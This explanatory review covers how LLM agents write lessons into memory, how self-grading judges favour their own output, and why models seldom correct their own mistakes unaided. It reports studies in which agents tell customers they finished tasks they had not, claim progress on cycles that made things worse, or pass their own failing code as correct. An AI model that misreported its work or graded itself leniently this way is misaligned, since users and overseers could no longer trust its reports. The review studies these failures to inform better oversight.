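# How a language model's trained priors shape the lessons it writes into memory

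## How agents write lessons into memory, and where the weights come in

A large language model produces text using billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and do not change in ordinary use. An agent is a language model connected to tools. It can search a website, run code or send a request to another program, then read the result and choose its next step. Retraining an agent after every task would be slow and expensive, and a developer who rents a model through a company's servers usually cannot do it at all. So developers let agents learn through text instead, without changing the weights. After a task, the model writes down what it learned and the software around it saves the note. On a later task, the software adds the note to the model's input along with the new instructions.

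The weak point is that the same model usually makes the attempt, judges it, explains it and writes the note. The note may therefore restate the model's prior, which is what its training would lead it to conclude before seeing any evidence, instead of reporting what happened. The agent's memory would then appear to record experience but contain what the weights already favoured. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between steps.

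### One cycle, step by step

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the process as two equations. Slightly shortened, they are:

$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t))$

$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$. A retrieval function $R$ picks relevant text from the memory store $M_t$, and the model $\pi$, with weights $\theta$, chooses an action $a_t$. The environment returns $o_t$, possibly with a score $r_t$, and an update function $U$ writes the new memory. Du attaches $\theta$ only to the choice of action. But in most of the systems below, the same model also performs the update $U$, and sometimes it assigns the score, so $\theta$ belongs in the second equation too.

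*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes a full cycle of attempt, reflection and retry from ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. The task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent searched the drawers, reached desk 1, which held both a mug and a lamp, took the mug, and left to look for a lamp. At desk 2, which had no lamp, it wrote in its reasoning that it had found one. It tried twice to use the lamp, and each time the game replied "Nothing happens." After this failure, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

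The lamp's location in that note came from the game, but the rule about order came from the model. The record gives that rule little support, since the agent took the mug first again on the successful attempt. The location was probably what helped, but the agent also saved a doubtful diagnosis to memory.

A trajectory is the raw record of what an agent saw, did and got back during one attempt. A lesson is a general statement that the model draws from one or more trajectories.

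| Step | What the world supplies | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Replies from tools, pages and programs | The actions and the reasoning between them |
| Grade | A test result, an answer key or a person's correction, if there is one | A self-grade, if there is not |
| Diagnosis | The trajectory | The choice of which event caused the outcome |
| Wording | Nothing new | How general and how confident the lesson sounds, and which details survive |
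| Storage | Size limits and fixed merging rules | In many designs, what to keep, edit or delete |
| Retrieval | The new task | In some designs, search queries or importance scores |
| Next attempt | New replies | How far to follow the lesson |

Diagnosing a failure is hard even for a careful writer. After a failed run of thirty actions, the agent often receives only the word "fail", but the note it writes is a paragraph long. Everything in that note beyond the fact of failure has to come from the trajectory or from the model's weights.

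### Five designs

Reflexion is the simplest method. The agent fails, writes a note and tries the same task again with the note in view. Its memory keeps only the last one to three notes. Shinn and colleagues tried several ways of judging an attempt. In ALFWorld, one was a fixed rule that flagged an attempt when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and an interpreter ran them. GPT-4 solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, with Reflexion and 80% without it.

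Those scores are now out of date, but the experiments reported with them are still relevant. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding reflection without tests lowered that to 52%, adding tests without reflection left it at 60%, and adding both raised it to 68%. The drop and the gain are only four problems each, so the evidence is only suggestive, but reflection helped only when the model had test results to reflect on. The model's own tests could also mislead it. On MBPP, another Python benchmark, 16.3% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and Reflexion did slightly worse on MBPP than GPT-4 alone.

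An agent can also reflect periodically, without a failure to trigger it. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town whose characters each keep a running list of observations. The model scores each new observation's importance from 1 to 10. For example, it gave tidying a room a 2 and asking someone on a date an 8. When the recent scores total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model reads its latest 100 records and poses three broad questions about them. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and writes insights that cite the records behind them. Later reflections can build on earlier ones. Retrieval ranks memories by how recently the agent used them, how important they are and how similar they are to the current situation. The design uses no external grading. The model's own importance scores affect both when it reflects and what it later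 recalls, so the weights influence the process before the model draws any lesson.

Reflexion's notes serve only the task that produced them. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) aims for rules that carry over to other tasks. Its agent first collects attempts by retrying tasks as Reflexion does. A writer model then compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or looks for what successes on different tasks have in common, and edits a shared list of rules by adding, rewording, upvoting or downvoting them. A new rule starts with a count of two and is deleted when the count reaches zero. Comparing a failure with a success narrows down the possible causes in a way that a lone failure cannot. But *ExpeL* also instructs the writer model to keep every rule general and not to mention the attempts behind it. This makes the rules portable but leaves them without the evidence they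 came from, and the same model that writes the rules also casts the votes that might remove a bad one.

In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), agents browse websites or repair software. The same model then judges, without access to the correct answers, whether the attempt succeeded, and writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the content. For a new task, the agent retrieves the lessons from the most similar past task. Depending on its verdict, the model is told to explain why the attempt worked or to reflect on why it failed, so a wrong verdict leads it to explain something that did not happen. On the shopping tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of web navigation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts matched the true outcome 72.7% of the time. Even so, the lessons raised that model's success rate across WebArena from 40.5% to 48.8%.

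Ouyang and colleagues then simulated judges of varying accuracy and found similar success rates for accuracies between 70% and 90%. The simulated judges erred at random, so this suggests that the method can tolerate noisy judgements. It is weaker evidence that the method can tolerate bias, because a judge that favours its own work errs mostly in one direction.

*Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), splits the work into three roles. A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector extracts lessons from the trajectory, and a Curator turns them into short entries, which ordinary code merges into a growing list. Each entry carries counts of how often the Generator marked it helpful or harmful. The main experiments used one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, for all three roles so that a stronger model could not pass knowledge to a weaker one. As a result, the three roles also shared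 the same priors.

ACE's results depended heavily on feedback from the environment. On AppWorld, where the agent writes code that either runs or fails, the average score rose from 42.4% to 57.2% without access to the correct answers, close to the 59.4% it reached with them. FiNER, a task of labelling terms in financial documents, provides no such signal. There, an agent that updated its memory as it went scored 76.7% when it saw the correct answers and 67.3% when it did not, below the 70.7% the same model scored with no memory. ACE did gain 11 points without correct answers on a second financial task, but Zhang and colleagues still conclude that the method depends on the quality of the feedback.

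### Model-written memory in products

By 2026 the large laboratories were selling agents that keep notes of this kind. *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Users write one, a file of standing instructions. The model, Claude, writes the other, called auto memory, which is on by default. It holds the build commands, debugging insights and preferences that Claude judges worth saving, and up to 200 lines of it load at the start of every session.

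Anthropic's *Memory tool*, written for developers who build their own agents, documents the commands Claude uses to create, edit and delete its own files. Turning the tool on adds an instruction for Claude to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to record its progress and thoughts as it works.

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature it calls dreaming, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from the company's developer conference. Claude reads an agent's memory store and transcripts of past sessions on a schedule. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, it then produces a reorganised store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. The old store stays intact, so a person can review the new one and reject it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) lists automatic updates as an alternative to this review.

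OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature, which is off by default. OpenAI's *Memories* says that Codex carries things such as preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls into later work, and advises teams to keep binding rules in checked-in documents rather than in memories. A companion feature, described in OpenAI's *Chronicle*, generates memories from what appears on the user's screen.

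In everyday use of such products, the most valuable outside signal is often a user's correction, which comes only when the user notices something wrong. Research has not focused on this gap. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more effort going into accumulating and retrieving stored material than into governing or repairing it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that in these systems the same model both writes and monitors the memory, and reports that the memory becomes more useful at first, then less useful as the model keeps rewriting it.

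### Prior, evidence and lesson

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a lesson ought to follow the evidence:

$p(\text{lesson} \mid \text{trajectory}) \propto p(\text{trajectory} \mid \text{lesson}) \times p(\text{lesson})$

The last term, the prior, is how plausible the lesson was to the model before the attempt. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable this particular record would be if the lesson were true. Multiplying the two for each competing lesson, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the posterior, which is how plausible each lesson should be afterwards. A language model does not carry out this calculation when it writes a note, but the rule is a standard for judging the note it writes.

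Take an invented example. An agent sends requests to an online service, and they fail because its access key has expired. It may write "this service is unreliable" or "check the key". Suppose the agent sees three failures with no explanation. An expired key makes every request fail, so such a record is quite likely if the key is the problem (say 90%). It is somewhat less likely if the service is merely unreliable (say 60%), because then a request would sometimes get through. Now suppose the reply says that the key has expired. That message has a 90% chance of appearing if the key is the problem and perhaps a 0.1% chance otherwise. Here is how much belief "this service is unreliable" should keep, for two models with opposite priors:

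| Prior for "this service is unreliable" | After three unexplained failures | After the message that the key has expired |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 14% | 0.03% |

The two models should write opposite lessons from the same vague record, each close to its prior, but they should agree when given the exact message, whatever their priors were. A stored note also tends to omit the probability. The model at 73% writes "this service is unreliable" without recording the remaining 27%, so an agent that reads the note may avoid the service and never find out about the key.

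Values are harder to infer from logs. A weight-level value is a preference that training has built into the weights, as opposed to one stated in a prompt or a note. A lesson such as "put privacy before speed" predicts very little about what a log will contain, so the likelihood hardly separates it from its rivals, and the rule leaves the prior almost unchanged. This is only an argument from the formula. All the scores above come from tasks with a checkable outcome, and none of them measures what happens to values.

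### Three claims that are easy to confuse

If a study finds that stored lessons are often wrong, that alone does not show that the prior caused the errors. In the example, the model at 73% is wrong about the service, but it reasoned correctly from a poor record.

A tendency for lessons to match the model's priors is not in itself a bias either. If a model that tends to attribute failures to keys encounters an expired key and writes "check the key", the lesson repeats its prior and is correct.

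The bias at issue is narrower. It occurs when the lesson agrees with the prior because the model gave the evidence too little weight. We can represent this in the formula by raising the likelihood to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so that the model follows Bayes' rule at $\lambda = 1$ and ignores the record at $\lambda = 0$. In the example, a model with the 80% prior that has read the message about the key would still favour "this service is unreliable" only if $\lambda$ were below about 0.2. That lesson is therefore a strong sign of discounting if the model wrote it after reading the exact message, but no sign of it if the model had seen only three unexplained failures.

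To count errors, a researcher needs to know the true cause of each failure. To measure agreement with the prior, they need to get the model's answer before showing it the log. To test for discounting, they need to give the same model the original record and a copy in which the decisive line is different, then measure how much the lesson changes.

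## Why models favour their own output when they grade it

Before an agent can draw a lesson from an attempt, something has to judge whether the attempt worked. Ouyang and colleagues' method, ReasoningBank, has the model judge its own attempt. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the model also gives a short reason for its verdict and receives that reason when it writes the lesson.

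Besides making random mistakes, a model grading text may rate its own output above output of equal or better quality from other sources. Researchers call this self-preference. Most of the evidence comes from short texts such as summaries and answers, and it is more contested than it looked in 2024.

### How to measure self-preference

In the usual pairwise test, a judge model reads a question and two anonymous answers, one of them its own, and picks the better one. Judges often favour answers in a particular position, so researchers run each pair twice with the order swapped. Researchers can instead show the judge one answer at a time, ask for a score (say from 1 to 5), and compare its average score for its own answers with its average for other models' answers. An agent grading its own attempt is closer to this second set-up, since it usually has no rival attempt to compare.

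Neither count reveals a bias without some independent measure of quality. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a dataset of 33,000 dialogues in which people compared two models' replies. They defined the bias as a difference between two rates of agreement:

$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$

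GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference, 0.52, is its bias score, the highest of the eight models. A judge that agrees with people equally often in both cases scores 0. Three models scored below 0, meaning they underrated their own replies.

People also have stylistic preferences, so a gap like this may reflect a difference in taste. In one dialogue, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. The human voter preferred the list and GPT-4 preferred its own reply, but neither choice is clearly wrong.

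A panel of other models can also serve as the reference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used one for medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

### Self-recognition

One early explanation was that models recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. The models summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then picked the better of two summaries, its own and one by a person or another model. In a separate prompt, it picked the one it had written. Without any special training, GPT-4 told its own summaries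 from the others with 73.5% accuracy. All three models also leaned towards their own summaries when picking the better one.

Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings for these pairs, so they based part of their case for a bias on how often each model preferred its own summaries. For two models, they added the share of its own summaries that each preferred over the other's. If the models agreed about quality, the shares would add up to one, but they added up to more. This rules out the possibility that both models were simply applying a common standard, but they could still have had different standards, with each writing to its own.

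Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training the finished models further on the narrow task of picking out their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, the models' accuracy rose above 90%. Their self-preference also rose, and across the fine-tuned versions it increased roughly linearly with accuracy.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed recognition on purpose and preference changed with it. They also checked whether fine-tuning had made the summaries better, which would have given the models a good reason to prefer them. It had not, as judges slightly disfavoured the new summaries, with an average preference of 0.46, where 0.5 is indifference.

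But fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices generally, which alone could move both scores away from the middle together. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or always answering "1", showed the same relationship between the two scores. Panickssery and colleagues count this as evidence against a confounding effect of the training, but it also means that both scores can move without training the model to recognise itself. They acknowledge that the correlation does not prove the causal claim, and that proving it would require tools for tracing what happens inside the model.

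### When the model's own answer really is better

The main objection to this is that a strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) addressed this objection with mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs, whose answers can be checked. Each of 11 judge models compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, where a judge's preference for its own answer is justified if that answer is correct and harmful if it is wrong.

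An invented example shows how the numbers relate. A judge compares its own answer with a rival's on 100 questions:

| | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the rival's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| The rival's answer is better | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge picks itself in 70 pairs and is right in 52 of them (74%). The harmful rate covers only the 40 pairs it should lose, and it picks itself in 18 of those (45%). Overall, the judge gives itself ten more wins than it deserves, because it takes 18 undeserved wins and misses 8 deserved ones. Wataoka and colleagues' formula would give a bias of 52/60 − 22/40, or about 0.32. The same behaviour can be reported as 70%, 45%, ten points or 0.32, depending on the measure, so figures from different studies are rarely comparable.

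Chen and colleagues found that when strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right. On the MATH500 problems, about 97% of the self-preferring verdicts from the largest Qwen2.5 model were correct. The model seldom gave a wrong answer when its opponent gave a right one, but when it did, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time. This share, called the harmful rate, tended to rise with the judge's ability, most clearly in mathematics and the multiple-choice questions. This is a problem for an agent learning from experience, because it misjudges the attempts it most needs to recognise as failures.

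The harmful rate covers only questions that the judge got wrong, and a model that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one. If it guessed, its harmful rate would be 50% even without self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, kept the same correct rival, and asked the judge again. In the example above, suppose the judge picks the other model's wrong answer in 16 of the 40 pairs, or 40%. Then only five of the 45 percentage points come from favouring its own work, and the other 40 come from judging those questions poorly.

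One study reran experiments from four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. Half the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the bias reversed. GPT-4 supported its own inferior summaries, as judged by GPT-5, about 20 percentage points less than it supported other models' inferior summaries.

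The remaining self-preference was concentrated in particular models and tasks. It was greater in larger models and in the Qwen2.5 family. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 went from 54% to 20 percentage points on MATH500, though that result rests on only 20 wrong answers. Some self-preference also remained on open-ended tasks. Roytburg and colleagues reused the data on such tasks from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of self-preference, and found that Google's Gemma 2 9B retained 23 of its original 44 points on general instructions.

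GPT-5, a more recent model, judged other models' code well but was much more lenient with its own. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges to check one objective criterion at a time, such as whether a program passes a given test. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures at 20 times the rate it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. No rate can exceed 100%, so it must have wrongly passed no more than about 5% of the unrelated models' failures on average.

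To test whether GPT-5's mistakes are simply harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues compared it with one strong rival at a time and kept only the tests that both programs failed. The ratio was still about 5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 against gpt-oss-120B and 12 against Qwen 3 235B, with wide margins of error. This control is imperfect because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one obvious and one subtle. Still, the judge's verdicts were right 97% of the time, so general incompetence at judging is a poor explanation for the results.

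GPT-5 was also an extreme case on that benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, and Qwen 3 235B showed no self-preference. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of the 12 judges had a statistically significant bias. Together with the result from Roytburg and colleagues, this suggests that self-preference is real but inconsistent across models and tasks, so a developer cannot assume that a figure for one model on one task will hold for others.

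It is also unclear how much reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict had lower rates of harmful self-preference. With the stricter control, Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results, including an increase for some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval and saw no reduction.

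Subjective criteria leave more room for the grader's taste. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by people, GPT-5 gave itself about four points out of 100 more than a panel of models did, after allowing for its general leniency. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. Judging tone is closer to expressing a preference than running a unit test is, but these criteria measure the quality of medical advice, so they do not test whether a model favours its own moral values.

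### Familiar wording

A rival explanation drops the idea of a "self" altogether. Judges may prefer text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. The standard measure of familiarity is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is low when the text continues as the model would have continued it, so a model's own output nearly always scores low.

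Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six models they first tested this way favoured the reply with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the judges favoured their own replies about as often as they favoured other models' replies, so authorship seemed to add nothing beyond the effect of perplexity. The analysis left out GPT-4, the model with by far the largest bias, because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities needed to compute perplexity.

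Later tests suggest that familiarity is at most part of the answer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges compare answers written in different languages. The difference in perplexity explained only about 9% to 16% of the variation in their preferences (a correlation of roughly −0.3 to −0.4), and judges still favoured English when the perplexity difference was equal. Pombal and colleagues looked at the quarter of outputs most familiar to each judge. Within that quarter, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook their own failures on programming tasks as those of unrelated models.

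Recognition was a better predictor in the same analysis. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge identified a program as its own and 0.72 when it did not. This is consistent with Panickssery and colleagues' view that recognition leads to approval, but the order could be reversed, because a model may answer "mine" for whichever programs look right to it.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the effect of wording on self-preference. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, none of which they had written, and then all ten judged the selections. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet self-preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues controlled for the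 quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

That result fits the familiarity account, but the second half of the experiment does not. Chae and colleagues labelled selections as the judge's own or as another model's, sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the average score by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. The label did not change the selection, so familiar wording cannot explain the difference. Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar effect on XSUM, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the labels were swapped. The effect was not clear on the other news collection or with Llama 2.

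If familiarity does matter, a lesson phrased as the model would phrase it has an advantage wherever the model scores memories, as in *Generative Agents*, or votes on which lessons to keep, as in ExpeL. A user's terse correction would start at a disadvantage against the model's own fluent paragraph, even if the correction were more accurate. This is a prediction, since the experiments above scored answers, summaries and story ingredients, not lessons. The result from Chae and colleagues suggests that the advantage would come from the wording more than the idea. A researcher could test the prediction by rewriting the same lesson in another model's style and counting how often the original model still keeps it.

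### From short texts to whole attempts

An agent's record of an attempt is longer than a news summary and contains replies from tools as well as the model's own words. The model has also often only just produced it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied this last difference. Models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated their correctness out of 10, and the researchers ran the project's tests to see which patches worked.

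The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect ratings 1. AUROC was 0.99 when the model's patch appeared in a new conversation, as if a user had supplied it. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's own previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in a single response. Ratings rose most for failing patches. Placing another model's patches in the same positions caused no such drop in AUROC.

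Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference, unlike in the experiment with story ingredients. This may be because code gives a judge more evidence to judge by than a list of ideas does, but no one has tested that. For designers of memory systems, where the text appears matters more than whether the model is told it wrote it. ReasoningBank supplies the finished trajectory in a fresh prompt, which should avoid part of the problem. An agent that takes notes mid-session is closer to the setup in which Khullar and colleagues found ratings least reliable.

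However, a fresh prompt is not enough on harder work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about four files. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each patch. It could read the code but not run the tests.

| Model | Average predicted chance of success | Actual success rate | AUROC |
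|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

These reviewers could barely tell successful patches from failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues also had models review each other's patches to check whether self-preference was the cause. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and every combination was overconfident. The models gave credit to work that looked plausible, whichever model had written it, much as we would expect from the control by Roytburg and colleagues.

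A trajectory can also contain the agent's own claim that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight model families. In 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, the agent told the customer it had done something it had not. In telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was only 3%. This suggests outside checking as the remedy, though with only three domains, other differences between them could explain the gap. In AppWorld, where agents operate personal apps through code, when older models such as GPT-4o failed a task and reported an outcome, they reported success 75.8% of the time.

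Advani then asked five models to judge the customer-service records. One of the five had also produced some of the conversations. None scored above 0.65 on AUROC, even when given a full specification of the task. They rated a record as more complete when it contained confident closing language, whether or not the agent had done the work. Using a different model as the grader removes self-preference in the strict sense, but the grader still reads the first model's account of events.

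Two smaller studies found similar results. In a robot simulation, *From Language to Action* (2026) found that every model that failed any trials reported success on at least some of them, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so on all of its failures. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran a pilot in which an agent repeatedly tried to improve something for simulated users whose reactions it could not see directly. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought none or made things worse. A separate judge with access to the full record also accepted many regressions. On another task, where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, that judge's false acceptances fell to zero. The pilot was small and used a single agent, but it suggests that a judge's access to evidence can matter more than its identity.

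The results on short texts apply only partly to agents grading their own attempts. Pombal and colleagues found the strongest self-preference in pairwise comparisons, which may overstate how much an agent favours itself when it grades a single attempt. Agents still overrate their attempts by wide margins for other reasons. Some of this overrating seems correctable. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) studied a small Qwen2.5 agent whose stated confidence at each step predicted the final outcome barely better than chance. Training that confidence against real outcomes raised its AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.85, so the agent's situation contained useful information that its original self-grades had not reflected.

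Agents' grading errors are also heavily biased towards optimism. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, 62% of the predictions on failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of the predictions on successful tasks put it below 30%. The random errors that Ouyang and colleagues simulated for ReasoningBank lack this bias, yet perfect verdicts still gave the best results. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that agents may later reuse wrong episodes that have inflated scores.

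## Why models seldom find their own mistakes without outside feedback

An agent that correctly grades an attempt as a failure still has to find the mistake before it can write a useful lesson. Often its only evidence is its own reading of what it did. Researchers study a simple form of this problem by asking a model a question with a known answer, asking it to review its reply, and checking whether the revised answer is better. The model writes nothing to memory in these experiments, but its review is much like an agent's diagnosis of a failure.

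### Reviewing without new information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises an answer with no information beyond its own review of it. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). The model answered each question, reviewed its answer and used the review to answer again. It then reviewed and revised its answer once more.

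| Model | Questions | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
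| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

No model finished with a higher score than it started with. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered a sample of at most 200 questions. Some of the losses are tiny, such as GPT-4-Turbo's final losses of two or three questions each, but Llama 2's are far too large to be chance.

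Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same questions. Huang and colleagues found that the software in those studies compared each answer with the key and ended the process as soon as the model was right. One of the methods they criticised for this was Reflexion, in which an agent writes a note after each failure. With the same stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

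That gain required little insight. The questions have five options, so a program that guessed at random among the options not yet rejected would go from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds. The stop signal also keeps the model from revising right answers, so accuracy cannot fall.

### The break-even point

Let $a$ be the share of questions a model first answers correctly, $h$ the share of those right answers that a review spoils, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

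$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)f - ah$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then reviews its answers. If it changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones, it loses four. If it also corrects 10% of the wrong answers, it gains two. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though the model corrects wrong answers at twice the rate it spoils right ones.

Revision raises accuracy only if $f/h$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. At 50% accuracy, the model has to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. At 80%, the rate has to be more than four times as high, and at 95%, more than nineteen times. A more accurate model therefore has to be much more selective about what it changes. The stop signal removes this difficulty by setting $h$ to zero, so that no right answers are spoiled.

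### Models also abandon right answers

A model that kept every answer it wrote would have $h$ and $f$ both at zero, so a review would cause no loss. The losses above come from models replacing answers that were right.

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka et al., 2023) measured how readily models change their answers when challenged. In its FlipFlop experiment, a simulated user asked a question with a fixed set of possible answers and then challenged the reply, whether it was right or wrong. Across ten models, seven tasks and five wordings of the challenge, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. The size of the drop depended heavily on the wording. It was about 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and about 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

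All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so the changes were not random. GPT-4 changed about 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But it had started at 88% accuracy, so to break even it would have had to change wrong answers at more than seven times the rate of right ones. Even if every wrong answer it changed had become right, it would have gained roughly 3.5 points and lost about 9.

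The same challenge followed both right and wrong answers, so it gave no evidence about whether an answer was right, and under Bayes' rule it should not have changed the model's belief. In ordinary use, a person who says "I don't think so" often has a reason, so giving way is not always a mistake. These models were from 2023, and later ones may be less easily swayed. Still, the result suggests that an agent diagnosing a failure may either defend the step that caused it or blame a step that was fine because something prompted it to look for a fault.

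### Finding a mistake and fixing it

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) separates two abilities that a review requires, finding a mistake and correcting it. Its dataset contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote to five kinds of puzzle. In one solution, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped one while merging two partial lists. For four of the five kinds, people with no special expertise marked the first faulty step, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly.

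Language models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 53% of the solutions. PaLM 2 had written the solutions, so GPT-4's failures cannot be due to favouring its own output.

Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of each mistake. The software removed the faulty step, had the model write a different one and let it continue from there. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when the software chose the step at random. So the model could often do better once it had the mistake's location, but the experiment does not show that it understood the mistake, since writing a different step in the right place was sometimes enough.

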